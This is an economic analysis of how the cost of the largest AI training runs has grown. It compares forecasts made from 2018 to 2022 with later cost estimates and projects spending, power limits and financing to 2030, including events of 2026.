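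The pauses don't seem to have reduced spending. Anthropic's delay changes how it uses its computing power more than how much it pays for it, because it owes its largest suppliers whether or not it trains a model. Its reported commitments rose slightly during November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and should make up for part of it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, in addition to dozens of engineers who have already moved.

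Six weeks makes little difference even to a forecast of what a final training run will cost. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, as they did up to 2023, they rise by about 11% in six weeks, whereas the estimate for a single run can be wrong by a factor of three.

Developers could therefore keep spending while wanting a joint slowdown, but their spending doesn't prove that rivals prevent one. Amodei said in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he has never proposed a limit on training budgets. Long contracts would keep much of the spending going even if developers trusted one another completely. The delays also show that developers can exercise some restraint despite competitive pressure, although most lasted only weeks.

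Outsiders can't tell from spending whether developers want to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modeled a two-sided race. In one version, both sides would rather pause, but each fears that the other won't. In another, both prefer to race. Either version could produce the same budgets, so outsiders have to rely on what developers say and on actions that involve a sacrifice, such as delays.

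Amodei (2026) also argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that a leading company can persuade others to copy its safety practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This admission is more credible than most executives' statements about competition, because it is awkward for Anthropic, which advertises its caution. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic's efforts induce other developers to race too. Neither estimates how much faster the others go or how much more they spend.

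### Other explanations for rising budgets

Customer demand explains much of the growth in capex. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributes the quarter's 82% growth in Google's cloud revenue to strong demand for AI infrastructure and services. A company with so many new customers would build data centres even if it had no competitors. But demand for existing models can't directly explain why Anthropic spends a growing share of its compute on work other than serving them. Demand could explain this indirectly, because a larger market makes the same improvement in quality more profitable. Present demand also doesn't explain Meta's promise in 2025 to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on superintelligence, which nobody was yet selling.

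Better returns to research are probably the strongest alternative to rivalry as an explanation for rising budgets. If developers discover that reinforcement learning or synthetic data produces much better models, each has a reason to spend more on it, so their budgets may rise at about the same time. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If he is right, computing power has become more useful for research, and even a developer with no rivals would want more of it.

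The cost of final training runs gives some support to this explanation. It was already rising steeply before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and competition for chatbot customers intensified, and its growth has not clearly accelerated since. Rivalry may have had a much greater effect on the rest of the research budget, but there is no comparable data on that spending from before 2022.

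Chip supply affects when budgets rise. Anthropic links its early 2026 results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months before, so it made many of those decisions between mid-2024 and mid-2025, too early for a rival's launch in spring 2026 to influence them. Alphabet has also warned that payment timing makes its quarterly capex vary. If chips arrive late, spending may jump months after the decision that caused it, and an unrelated launch may appear to be the reason.

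When chips are scarce, rivalry can also raise developers' costs, as the higher GPU rents of 2026 suggest. Developers that bid for the same capacity raise one another's budgets, but the extra money doesn't pay for larger training runs.

Readily available funding has a similar effect on budgets because a developer can spend only what it earns or raises. Heninger estimated in 2025 that the total capital OpenAI had received was growing 2.2-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold for Anthropic and 3.3-fold for xAI. Anthropic's and xAI's rates may be similar because both benefited from the same enthusiasm among investors. Heninger assumes that developers spend most of what they raise, so we can't tell from his figures whether they spend more because money is available or raise more because they plan to spend it. Developers also announce funding before they receive all of it. OpenAI received only $10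 billion of its $40 billion round at first, and $20 billion of the remainder depended on the company restructuring itself.

Investors' enthusiasm depends partly on rivalry, since each new model helps a developer persuade them that it can win. More money does not always lead to an earlier training run. Anthropic announced its six-week delay less than two weeks after the largest share sale in history.

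## Forecasts made from 2018 to 2022 and how they turned out

Forecasters writing before ChatGPT had no prospectuses or leaked accounts to work from. They had a few rough estimates of what individual runs had cost, and a graph of how fast the largest runs were growing. Most of them combined the two in the same way. They took the cost *C*₀ of the largest run so far, applied a growth rate, and stopped at a spending ceiling *K*, the most they thought anyone could pay. If costs grow tenfold every *T* years, they reach the ceiling after

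$$t = T\,\log_{10}\frac{K}{C_0}$$

years. A $10 million run that grows tenfold every two years reaches a $10 billion ceiling in six years. Doubling the ceiling postpones that date by only about seven months, while doubling *T* postpones it by six years. An error in the growth rate therefore does far more damage than an equally large error in the ceiling.

### Carey's limits on the 2018 trend

In May 2018, OpenAI published an analysis showing that the computation used in the largest AI experiments had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. This was a 300,000-fold rise from the image classifier AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Two months later, Carey (2018) asked in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts how long anyone could afford to continue this trend.

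Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at Google's public cloud prices, but he assumed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that, or roughly $3 million. Cottier and colleagues' amortized estimate is lower, at $600,000.

At OpenAI's rate, computation grew tenfold in a little under a year. The price of computing was falling much more slowly, tenfold every 4 to 12 years depending on the period Carey examined. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

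He then set ceilings on what a company and the US government could spend on one experiment. For a company, he used $20 billion, around the annual research and development budget of Amazon or Google at the time. For the government, he used 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, by analogy with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Starting from $10 million, the cost of an experiment would reach the company ceiling in about 3.7 to 4.6 years, between spring 2022 and early 2023, and the government ceiling in 4.9 to 6 years, by mid-2024 at the latest.

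Carey's calculation contains a small error. It uses 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase in computation, as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this shortens the two periods to 3.5 to 4.2 years and 4.5 to 5.5 years, which doesn't affect his argument.

Carey's dates were upper bounds on how long the trend could last, not a prediction of a $20 billion experiment in 2022. He noted that the trend might stop sooner if AI research proved less economically useful than expected. Much cheaper specialised hardware could extend it by three or four years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years, which Carey called a bold prediction. That would have meant a training run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 145,000 times the compute used for AlphaGo Zero. Grok 4, the largest documented run, used about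 a fortieth of that.

### Cotra's billion-dollar run

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most influential forecast of the period in a 2020 draft report. She wanted to estimate when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her answer depended partly on how much she expected people to be willing to spend. Hadshar quotes her arguments for this spending forecast at length in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

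Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months. Her conservative forecast for that year was $300 million. She guessed that the largest unreleased run had already cost between $2 million and $8 million, and thought it quite likely that a run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. She thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run with only promising research results or very modest commercial value to show for it.

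For later years, Cotra based her forecast on how much a company could raise if it believed it was about to train a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought such a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for one project, which would provide another $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected AI companies to grow faster than the economy, so she thought one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a single project by 2040. Because a whole project, including salaries, data and experiments, might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing power for its final training run, she estimated that about $100 billion would be available for that run.

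An increase from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra described this doubling time as about two years, and Epoch AI used that figure when it summarised her report in 2022. Cotra's model uses 2.5 years, according to Hadshar. Cotra also assumed that spending on one run would never exceed 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and she expected that GDP to grow by 3% a year. If the ceiling was $200 billion in 2018, spending that doubled every two years would reach it in about 2042.

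In August 2022, after technology shares had fallen sharply, Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" to her than before. In the same update, however, she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

### A warning that costs would become infeasible

In *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated the cost of following OpenAI's trend at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). By the end of 2021, the trend implied a training run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost more than $450 million.

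If the trend continued, a single training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion, by May 2023. It would exceed a year's spending on an Apollo-sized programme, about $450 billion, in October 2024, and US GDP in June 2026. Even if the amount of computation a dollar bought doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and perhaps already had. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, while the trend implied 20,000. The developers of Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest language models of 2021, had estimated that a model about twice its size would need 42,000, which would have put that model a year behind the trend.

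Cost was one of three obstacles they described. They also expected a shortage of chips, since by the end of 2025 a model on the trend would have needed every accelerator in every data centre for three years. The third obstacle was the difficulty of moving data between thousands of chips, which they called arguably the main impediment to larger models. They expected future progress to depend far more on better algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in computing power, and advised policymakers to invest in talented researchers rather than simply outspend rivals.

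### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on AI and other global risks. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments, and could revise their forecasts until 31 October.

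For one question, forecasters predicted how much would be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Just over 30 superforecasters answered, and their median for 2024 was $35 million. They also estimated the amount that the true figure had only a 5% chance of exceeding, and the median was $70 million. The experts' median for 2024 was $60 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Few of these experts worked on AI, as only five to seven AI specialists answered the questions used in that comparison.

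The superforecasters also expected very slow growth. Their median forecasts for the cost of the largest training run were $35 million in 2024 and about $300 million in 2050, which implies a doubling every 8.4 years. xAI probably spent more than $300 million on Grok 4 less than three years after the tournament closed.

Hadshar also quotes the teams' written reasons for such low figures. Most teams started from the cost of recent projects and applied a modest multiplier. Several forecasters thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years. Meta and Google were cutting costs, and one team wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over. Others expected falling chip prices and better algorithms to offset the cost of any increase in model size. DeepMind had recently shown that large language models needed much more training data than developers had assumed, and some teams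 thought a shortage of text would keep the next models small. A few suspected that researchers had been spending money to show off and that their employers would soon stop it.

One team also cited an AI Impacts post, evidently Carey's, to show that the old trend would require a $200 billion experiment by 2023 or 2024. That is a good reason to expect the trend to end, but not to expect it to end at $35 million. Even Carey's ceiling for a single company was almost 600 times higher.

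Forecasters who gave higher figures looked at company budgets and the cost of past megaprojects. They argued that AI would earn money and so attract more investment, that governments might start a national or international project, and that there was "strong competition between players with deep pockets". The last point was one of the few direct references to commercial rivalry in any of these forecasts. Cotra's calculation depends on the value of a transformative model to whoever trains it, and would be much the same if only one company were trying to train one.

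When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending contributed more to this shift than any other change.

Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* is a similar question on a forecasting website that anyone can join. It covers several years, one of which has resolved at $178 million. The final median forecast for that year was $127.7 million, and half of the combined forecast lay between $60 million and $214 million. The median was somewhat low, but far closer than the superforecasters' forecast. The Metaculus medians for three other years are $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion, the last of which appears to be the top of the question's scale. The listing doesn't label the years, so these figures can't be compared with cost estimates for the same date.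 The question attracted only 25 forecasters, according to the count shown beside a related question, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021).

### How the forecasts scored

The table compares each forecast with the largest training run from about the same date for which outsiders have estimated a cost. All the estimates are for the final run at rental prices, because the best reconstruction of GPT-4.5 uses rental prices. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high.

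| Forecast | Date | Forecast cost | Best estimate | Forecast ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, trend reaches company ceiling | Spring 2022 to early 2023 | $20 billion | $78 million (GPT-4) | About 260 |
| Carey, trend reaches government ceiling | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 | $200 billion | $191 million (Gemini Ultra) | About 1,050 |
| Cotra, "quite likely" minimum | End of 2020 | $20 million | $4.6 million (GPT-3) | About 4 |
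| Cotra, main forecast | 2025 | $1 billion | $400 million to $490 million (GPT-4.5, Grok 4) | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| Cotra, conservative forecast | 2025 | $300 million | $400 million to $490 million (GPT-4.5, Grok 4) | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Lohn and Musser, trend if it continued | October 2024 | $450 billion | $400 million (GPT-4.5) | About 1,100 |
| Tournament superforecasters | End of 2024 | $35 million | $400 million (GPT-4.5) | 0.09 |
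| Tournament experts | End of 2024 | $60 million | $400 million (GPT-4.5) | 0.15 |

The three very large ratios come from a trend that Carey, like Lohn and Musser, correctly expected to break. The size of the ratios shows how completely it broke. Carey's figures also include the cost of early experiments. Multiplying GPT-4's cost by 2.2, the median factor that Cottier and colleagues used to account for such experiments, gives about $170 million, which is less than 1% of Carey's ceiling for a company.

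Of the forecasts for 2025 that were too high, Cotra's main forecast was the closest, and her conservative forecast was even closer. Her figure for 2020 was too high by a factor of four, unless some company had secretly completed a much more expensive run. That is possible, because her forecast explicitly included unreleased models. The doubts she expressed in August 2022 moved her in the right direction, although the market downturn she cited as the reason didn't last.

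The superforecasters' error is large, but its size depends on which costs and models are counted. GPT-4.5 may have cost as little as $130 million or as much as $1.2 billion, so even the lowest estimate is almost four times their median forecast. Its amortized cost was probably about $200 million, half its rental cost, which would make their forecast too low by a factor of six rather than eleven. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's size, but the model belongs in the comparison because the question covered the largest experiment whether or not its developer disclosed it. Without GPT-4.5, the highest amortized cost by the end of 2024 would be $50 million, for Llama 3.1-405B, and the superforecasters would look quite accurate.

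GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. Hadshar points out that if it cost $50 million, as Epoch AI estimated in 2023, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already out of date when they submitted it. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known this for certain.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post on Cotra's report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges her "pretty close" on how quickly willingness to spend would grow and far too low on how quickly algorithms would improve. The judgment on spending is fair for the level she forecast for 2025 but generous for her growth rates, which were too fast up to 2025 and then slowed to between 32% and 41% a year. If the cost of the largest training run kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, it would overtake her forecast around the start of 2027, and the gap would then widen.

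To predict the size of training runs, forecasters had to predict the price of computing as well as spending. Together, the superforecasters' medians for spending and prices imply a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, one-twentieth the size of Grok 4's run half a year later. Cotra's figures imply 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025, almost eight times the size of Grok 4's run. In the tournament, the superforecasters predicted retail chip prices, which explains some of the gap between their forecast and Cotra's. Hadshar also quotes a team that found that five of its eight members had used outdated price data.

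### Mistaken growth rates

Most of the error came from growth rates. The cost of frontier runs at rental prices grew about 2.5-fold a year up to 2023. Carey's figures imply 5- to 8-fold growth a year, and Lohn and Musser's trend at constant prices implies nearly 12-fold. Cotra expected costs to quadruple every year until 2025, while the superforecasters expected them to grow less than 10% a year.

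Carey's method works fairly well with a better growth rate. Growth of 2.5 times a year from July 2018, starting at his figure of $3 million for AlphaGo Zero's final run, gives $1.2 billion by the end of 2024. That is three times the estimate for GPT-4.5, but his original rates give between $140 billion and $1.7 trillion.

OpenAI's trend was a poor basis for forecasts. Epoch AI found that it was too aggressive and already showed signs of breaking when OpenAI published it. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days in 2017, and GPT-3 used only about twice as much in 2020. Lohn and Musser nevertheless wrote that the 3.4-month doubling time had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, though they also noted that GPT-3 was well below the trend.

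The superforecasters made the opposite mistake and expected the same lull after AlphaGo Zero to continue. Extending a longer-run trend would have helped. If GPT-3's cost of $4.6 million had grown 2.5-fold a year, the largest run would have cost about $280 million by the end of 2024. This comparison benefits from hindsight, because researchers calculated the rate from data that runs to 2023. But the tournament's other results also favour simple extrapolation. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, and the group medians didn't clearly beat it either.

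The same analysis found that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. On four AI benchmark questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts in the field. The superforecasters' low spending forecast fits this pattern and may have followed from it, since someone who expects AI to improve slowly has little reason to think companies will pay ten times as much to train it.

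### Ceilings and the ability to raise money

The ceilings are harder to score because no known run has come near them. Even a $1 billion run would use only a twentieth of Carey's $20 billion, so his ceiling could be far off without having affected any forecast so far. By 2026, though, it clearly wasn't a sensible measure of what a company could pay. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year. Alphabet planned capex of $195 billion to $205 billion, about as much as Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment, although capex pays for much more than training.

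Carey measured ability to pay by the existing research budgets of large companies. Used alone, that measure would have ruled out OpenAI and Anthropic, which became two of the biggest spenders. In 2018, OpenAI had no comparable budget or older business, and Anthropic did not yet exist. Both later raised tens of billions of dollars from investors who expected future profits, and then earned large sums from customers.

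Cotra came closer, because she considered how much companies could borrow against their market value and expected AI companies to attract more investment as they grew. But the companies she listed were technology giants with large cash reserves, and she didn't expect any of them to be able to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a single AI project until about 2040. By November 2026, Anthropic, then five years old, had signed contracts to pay $900.9 billion, more than Cotra thought an established giant could borrow, though the contracts run for many years and cover serving customers as well as research.

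These forecasters also paid little attention to suppliers as a source of money, though by 2026 chipmakers and cloud companies were helping developers commit to far more computing power than they could buy with their own cash. In the tournament, one team thought that cost-cutting at Meta and Google could reduce spending. ChatGPT appeared a month after the forecasts closed, and multiplying past project costs could not capture how quickly developers' ability to raise money changed.

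But better forecasts of fundraising would not have been enough to predict the cost of the largest run. OpenAI had about $5 billion of research compute in 2024 and spent only about a tenth of it on final runs. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final run. That range fits Denain and Wu's later multiple of about 4 to 10 reasonably well, though theirs covers a year of research compute and excludes salaries. Carey instead assumed that one experiment could use up an entire research budget, but even a company determined to beat its rivals would be unlikely to spend that much on one experiment.

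## Projections to 2030 and what could stop the growth

Most current projections give either the price of the hardware a training run would need or a company's total compute spending, rather than the cost of the run itself. The figures for a single cluster in 2030 range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, and treating them as training costs would greatly overstate what a run will cost.

### What the projections measure

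The best historical data are on hardware. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. Among the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating, the purchase price of the hardware rose 1.9-fold a year. In March 2025, the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of 300 megawatts. If the trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. The data centre around it would cost roughly another $90 billion.

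The $200 billion is the cost of acquiring the machine. By Cottier and colleagues' method, the amortized cost of a 93-day run on it would be about $16 billion, plus energy.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios for the cost of the hardware used in the largest training run. In the median scenario, the hardware costs $200 billion in 2030. In the conservative one, developers finish the clusters they are already building, at around $10 billion each, but AI progress falls short of their expectations and spending levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive one, investors expect widespread automation to bring in trillions of dollars, and the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion.

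The two $200 billion figures are not independent, since Sanders and another author of the supercomputer study work at Epoch AI. The median scenario already allows for some slowdown. Epoch AI puts past growth in this investment at about threefold a year, and tripling annually from Colossus's $7 billion would pass $200 billion in spring 2028. Epoch AI lowered the investment figures in its scenarios because the first version implied an unreasonably high demand for power in 2030.

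*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of extremely fast AI progress, predicts a leading developer's total spending on compute. Dean starts from chip production and expects the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year. The leading developer's share of that stock also grows, so its computing power rises 3.4-fold a year. Because computation gets cheaper, its compute costs rise more slowly, from $16 billion in 2025 to $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027. Its revenue rises from $14 billion to $45 billion and then $140 billion over the same years.

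Dean's figures for 2025 were very close to OpenAI's results of about $16 billion in compute spending and $13 billion in revenue. For 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion, more than Dean forecast, and to earn about $35 billion, less than Dean forecast. If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third, it will have spent about $29 billion on compute in 2026, which is below Dean's forecast, and earned about $50 billion, which is above it.

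The forecast is much weaker on training. Dean assumes that training runs take 40% of a leading developer's compute until 2026 and 20% by the end of 2027, when AI systems do much of the research. He calls this a best guess. For 2024, the assumption implies about $2.4 billion of training runs, five times what Denain and Wu attribute to the final runs of OpenAI's released models. Some of the difference may come from runs for models that OpenAI never released.

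### OpenAI's plan and its revisions

OpenAI's plan is the most detailed of any company's to become public, and it changed repeatedly during 2026. In February, OpenAI told investors that computing would cost about $600 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the figure had reached $856 billion by July. The July presentation, which covers 2026 to 2030, also projects $840 billion of revenue and $262 billion of other costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, leaving investors and lenders to cover the remaining $278 billion. OpenAI expected its yearly revenue to grow from $36 billion to $350 billion over the period.

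The plan implies much slower growth than in 2026, when OpenAI's compute bill was on course to triple. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and grows its spending at a constant rate, it needs about 1.65-fold growth a year to reach a total of $856 billion through 2030. It would then spend around $365 billion in 2030, more than its expected revenue, so it probably plans to spend more of the money earlier.

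OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). It still forecasts that revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027. But in November its sales were running at $50 billion a year, about the same as in September and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

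None of these totals separates spending on training from spending on serving customers. The large cloud companies reveal even less about 2030, usually giving figures for only the next year or so. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" on capex in 2027 than its $220 billion in 2026, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Slides 3% as AI Spending Fears Grip Wall Street*.

### One run carried to 2030

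Grok 4, at about $500 million in July 2025, is the latest training run with a detailed public cost estimate. The table shows what a run of the same rank would cost in later years at three growth rates. The fastest is the 2.4-fold annual growth seen up to 2023, and the slowest is close to the rate Cotra expected after 2025.

The last two columns show the estimated size of company that could afford such a run. The estimates assume that final runs take 10% to 23% of research compute spending, the range that Denain and Wu found. They also assume that research compute takes 36% of revenue, about the share that Anthropic spent on research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

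| Growth in the cost of a run | July 2028 | July 2030 | Research compute in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold every year | $6.9 billion | $40 billion | $170 billion to $400 billion | $480 billion to $1.1 trillion |
| Doubling every year | $4 billion | $16 billion | $70 billion to $160 billion | $190 billion to $440 billion |
| Doubling every two years | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $12 billion to $28 billion | $34 billion to $78 billion |

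After five years, the highest figure is 14 times the lowest. The estimate for Grok 4 could be wrong by a factor of three, but that error would change all three rows by the same factor.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, equivalent to $68 billion a year, could already support the slowest path. OpenAI's revenue forecast of $350 billion in 2030 is within the range needed for costs to double every year. By the same ratios, that revenue would support final runs costing $13 billion to $29 billion. For costs to keep growing 2.4-fold a year, at least one developer would need to earn far more than OpenAI expects to, or spend a larger share of its revenue on research.

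Investors can fill part of the gap. In OpenAI's July plan, outside money and existing cash cover about a quarter of all costs. The same share would lower the revenue needed in each row by about a quarter, but the fastest path would still require $360 billion to $820 billion a year in revenue.

### From revenue to training budget and back

AI developers get money from sales and from investors who expect future sales. They use it to buy or rent computing power, some of which goes into research and training. Better models then attract more customers, and the cycle repeats with more money. Pilz and colleagues describe this loop as the main reason AI supercomputers have grown so fast since the early 2020s.

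How long the loop can sustain rapid growth depends on how strongly revenue responds to spending. Suppose a developer always spends the same share of its revenue on research, and a budget that is 1% larger raises the next year's revenue by *ε* percent. If the budget grows by a factor *g* this year, its growth next year is

$$g_{t+1} = g_t^{\,\varepsilon}$$

With *ε* at 1, a budget that triples this year will triple every year. With *ε* at 0.8, its growth falls from 3-fold to 2.4-fold, 2.0-fold, 1.8-fold and 1.6-fold in successive years. No developer has published a value for *ε*, and the calculation leaves out customers who would have come without a better model. But it shows that growth can gradually slow without a crash or a failed training run if spending becomes even slightly less effective at raising revenue.

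Each step can fail separately:

- **Sales to funds.** Investors may refuse to pay for growth that they used to finance. OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.
- **Funds to capacity.** Money doesn't help if there is no power or if rivals bid up the price of the same chips.
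- **Capacity to a better model.** A large research budget may produce a disappointing result. People familiar with OpenAI's business blamed much of its autumn slowdown on the weak debut of GPT-6.2.
- **A better model to sales.** Customers may not need the improvement, or rivals may match it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices on some of their models.

Competition makes the last two steps riskier for each developer, but a failure at one company would not necessarily stop the industry's largest budget from growing. If OpenAI's missing customers went to Anthropic, Anthropic now has more to spend on training. Anthropic has not yet reported fourth-quarter revenue, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that happened or whether customers were spending less on AI overall.

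### Longer lead times

As clusters become more expensive, they take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time, the period between planning a project and releasing the resulting model.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
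| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Get a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI expects investors to increase spending in stages, checking the returns from each stage before paying for the next. Longer lead times mean a longer wait at every stage. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year in mid-2025, and at that rate a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the delays, the date slips to about 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

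The estimate applies to a developer's total computing power. Epoch AI thinks the computation in final training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers can move chips from other work to training.

So far, investors and suppliers have been less cautious than this argument assumes. OpenAI's expected compute bill roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and developers have signed contracts for capacity years ahead, before they know what current models will earn. Committing early saves time but makes mistakes more expensive. Builders can also work much faster than usual. xAI completed the first part of Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI accepts that the delay per tenfold increase may be only half as long as it estimates, but still expects a slowdown.

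### Power and the length of a run

In 2024, Epoch AI examined how power, chip production, data, and the minimum time computations take could limit training up to 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible. That is about 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Power would probably be the first limit to stop larger runs, followed by chip production.

To estimate the power such a run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1-405B, which used 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be about 5,000 times larger, but more efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, simpler arithmetic by a factor of two and a longer run by a factor of three. With these reductions, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

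Epoch AI expected the largest single sites to have 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030. At the supercomputer study's ratio of hardware to power, a 5-gigawatt site would hold about $110 billion of hardware, just over half the projected $200 billion. A developer could get around this limit by spreading one run across several sites. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the best-supplied US company could gather 8 gigawatts this way, with a range of 2 to 45.

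Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of training, so a well-funded developer could pay a lot more for it. Epoch AI expects the infrastructure to power a large cluster to cost about 40% as much as the chips. But new power plants take three to five years, and local opposition can stop a data centre however much its owner is willing to pay. Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres in the midterm elections of November 2026.

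Spreading a training run over more time reduces the number of chips and the power it needs at any one time. If, for simplicity, the $16 billion run in the middle row of the earlier table used H100s at $2 an hour, it would need 3.7 million chips and about 6.3 gigawatts over 90 days. Over a full year, it would need about 900,000 chips and 1.6 gigawatts, which would fit on one large site.

But few developers would want to wait that long. By the time the run ended, rivals would have released several models and researchers would have found better training methods. Epoch AI therefore considers runs of more than a year unlikely. Pilz and colleagues found that the length of the largest runs had been growing 1.4-fold a year, which would bring it to 16 months by 2030. If developers keep their runs much shorter than that, they'll need larger clusters to maintain the same growth in computation, and will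 reach the power limit sooner. Competition can therefore make training harder to expand, even as it gives developers a reason to spend more.

### The autumn of 2026

Shareholders had tolerated very large spending plans for years, but many lost patience in October 2026. In one week that month, the 20 most valuable AI and chip companies lost over $1 trillion in value amid worries about how companies would finance AI. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, after its second consecutive quarter of negative free cash flow, meaning it had spent more than its business brought in. Amazon had a shortfall of $42.4 billion over twelve months.

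The S&P 500 fell 4.4% after the midterm votes, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 17.9%. Nvidia's fall exaggerates investors' doubts about AI because the company also faced a leadership scandal and a reported investigation of its accounts.

Lenders' doubts affect training budgets more directly than share prices do, because so much of the new capacity depends on debt. According to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), companies issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, including $279 billion from the technology giants, which was over two and a half times their 2025 total.

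By late November, investors demanded a yield of almost 18% on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to developers. The cost of insuring against a default by Oracle, Alphabet or SpaceX had reached a record, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A cloud company that pays 18% on new loans has to charge much higher rents or cancel projects, and either would leave developers with less computing power for their money.

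AI was only one reason borrowing became more expensive. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, and that yields on long-term government bonds rose to levels last seen in 2002. These changes make data centres harder to finance, even for investors who expect strong demand for AI.

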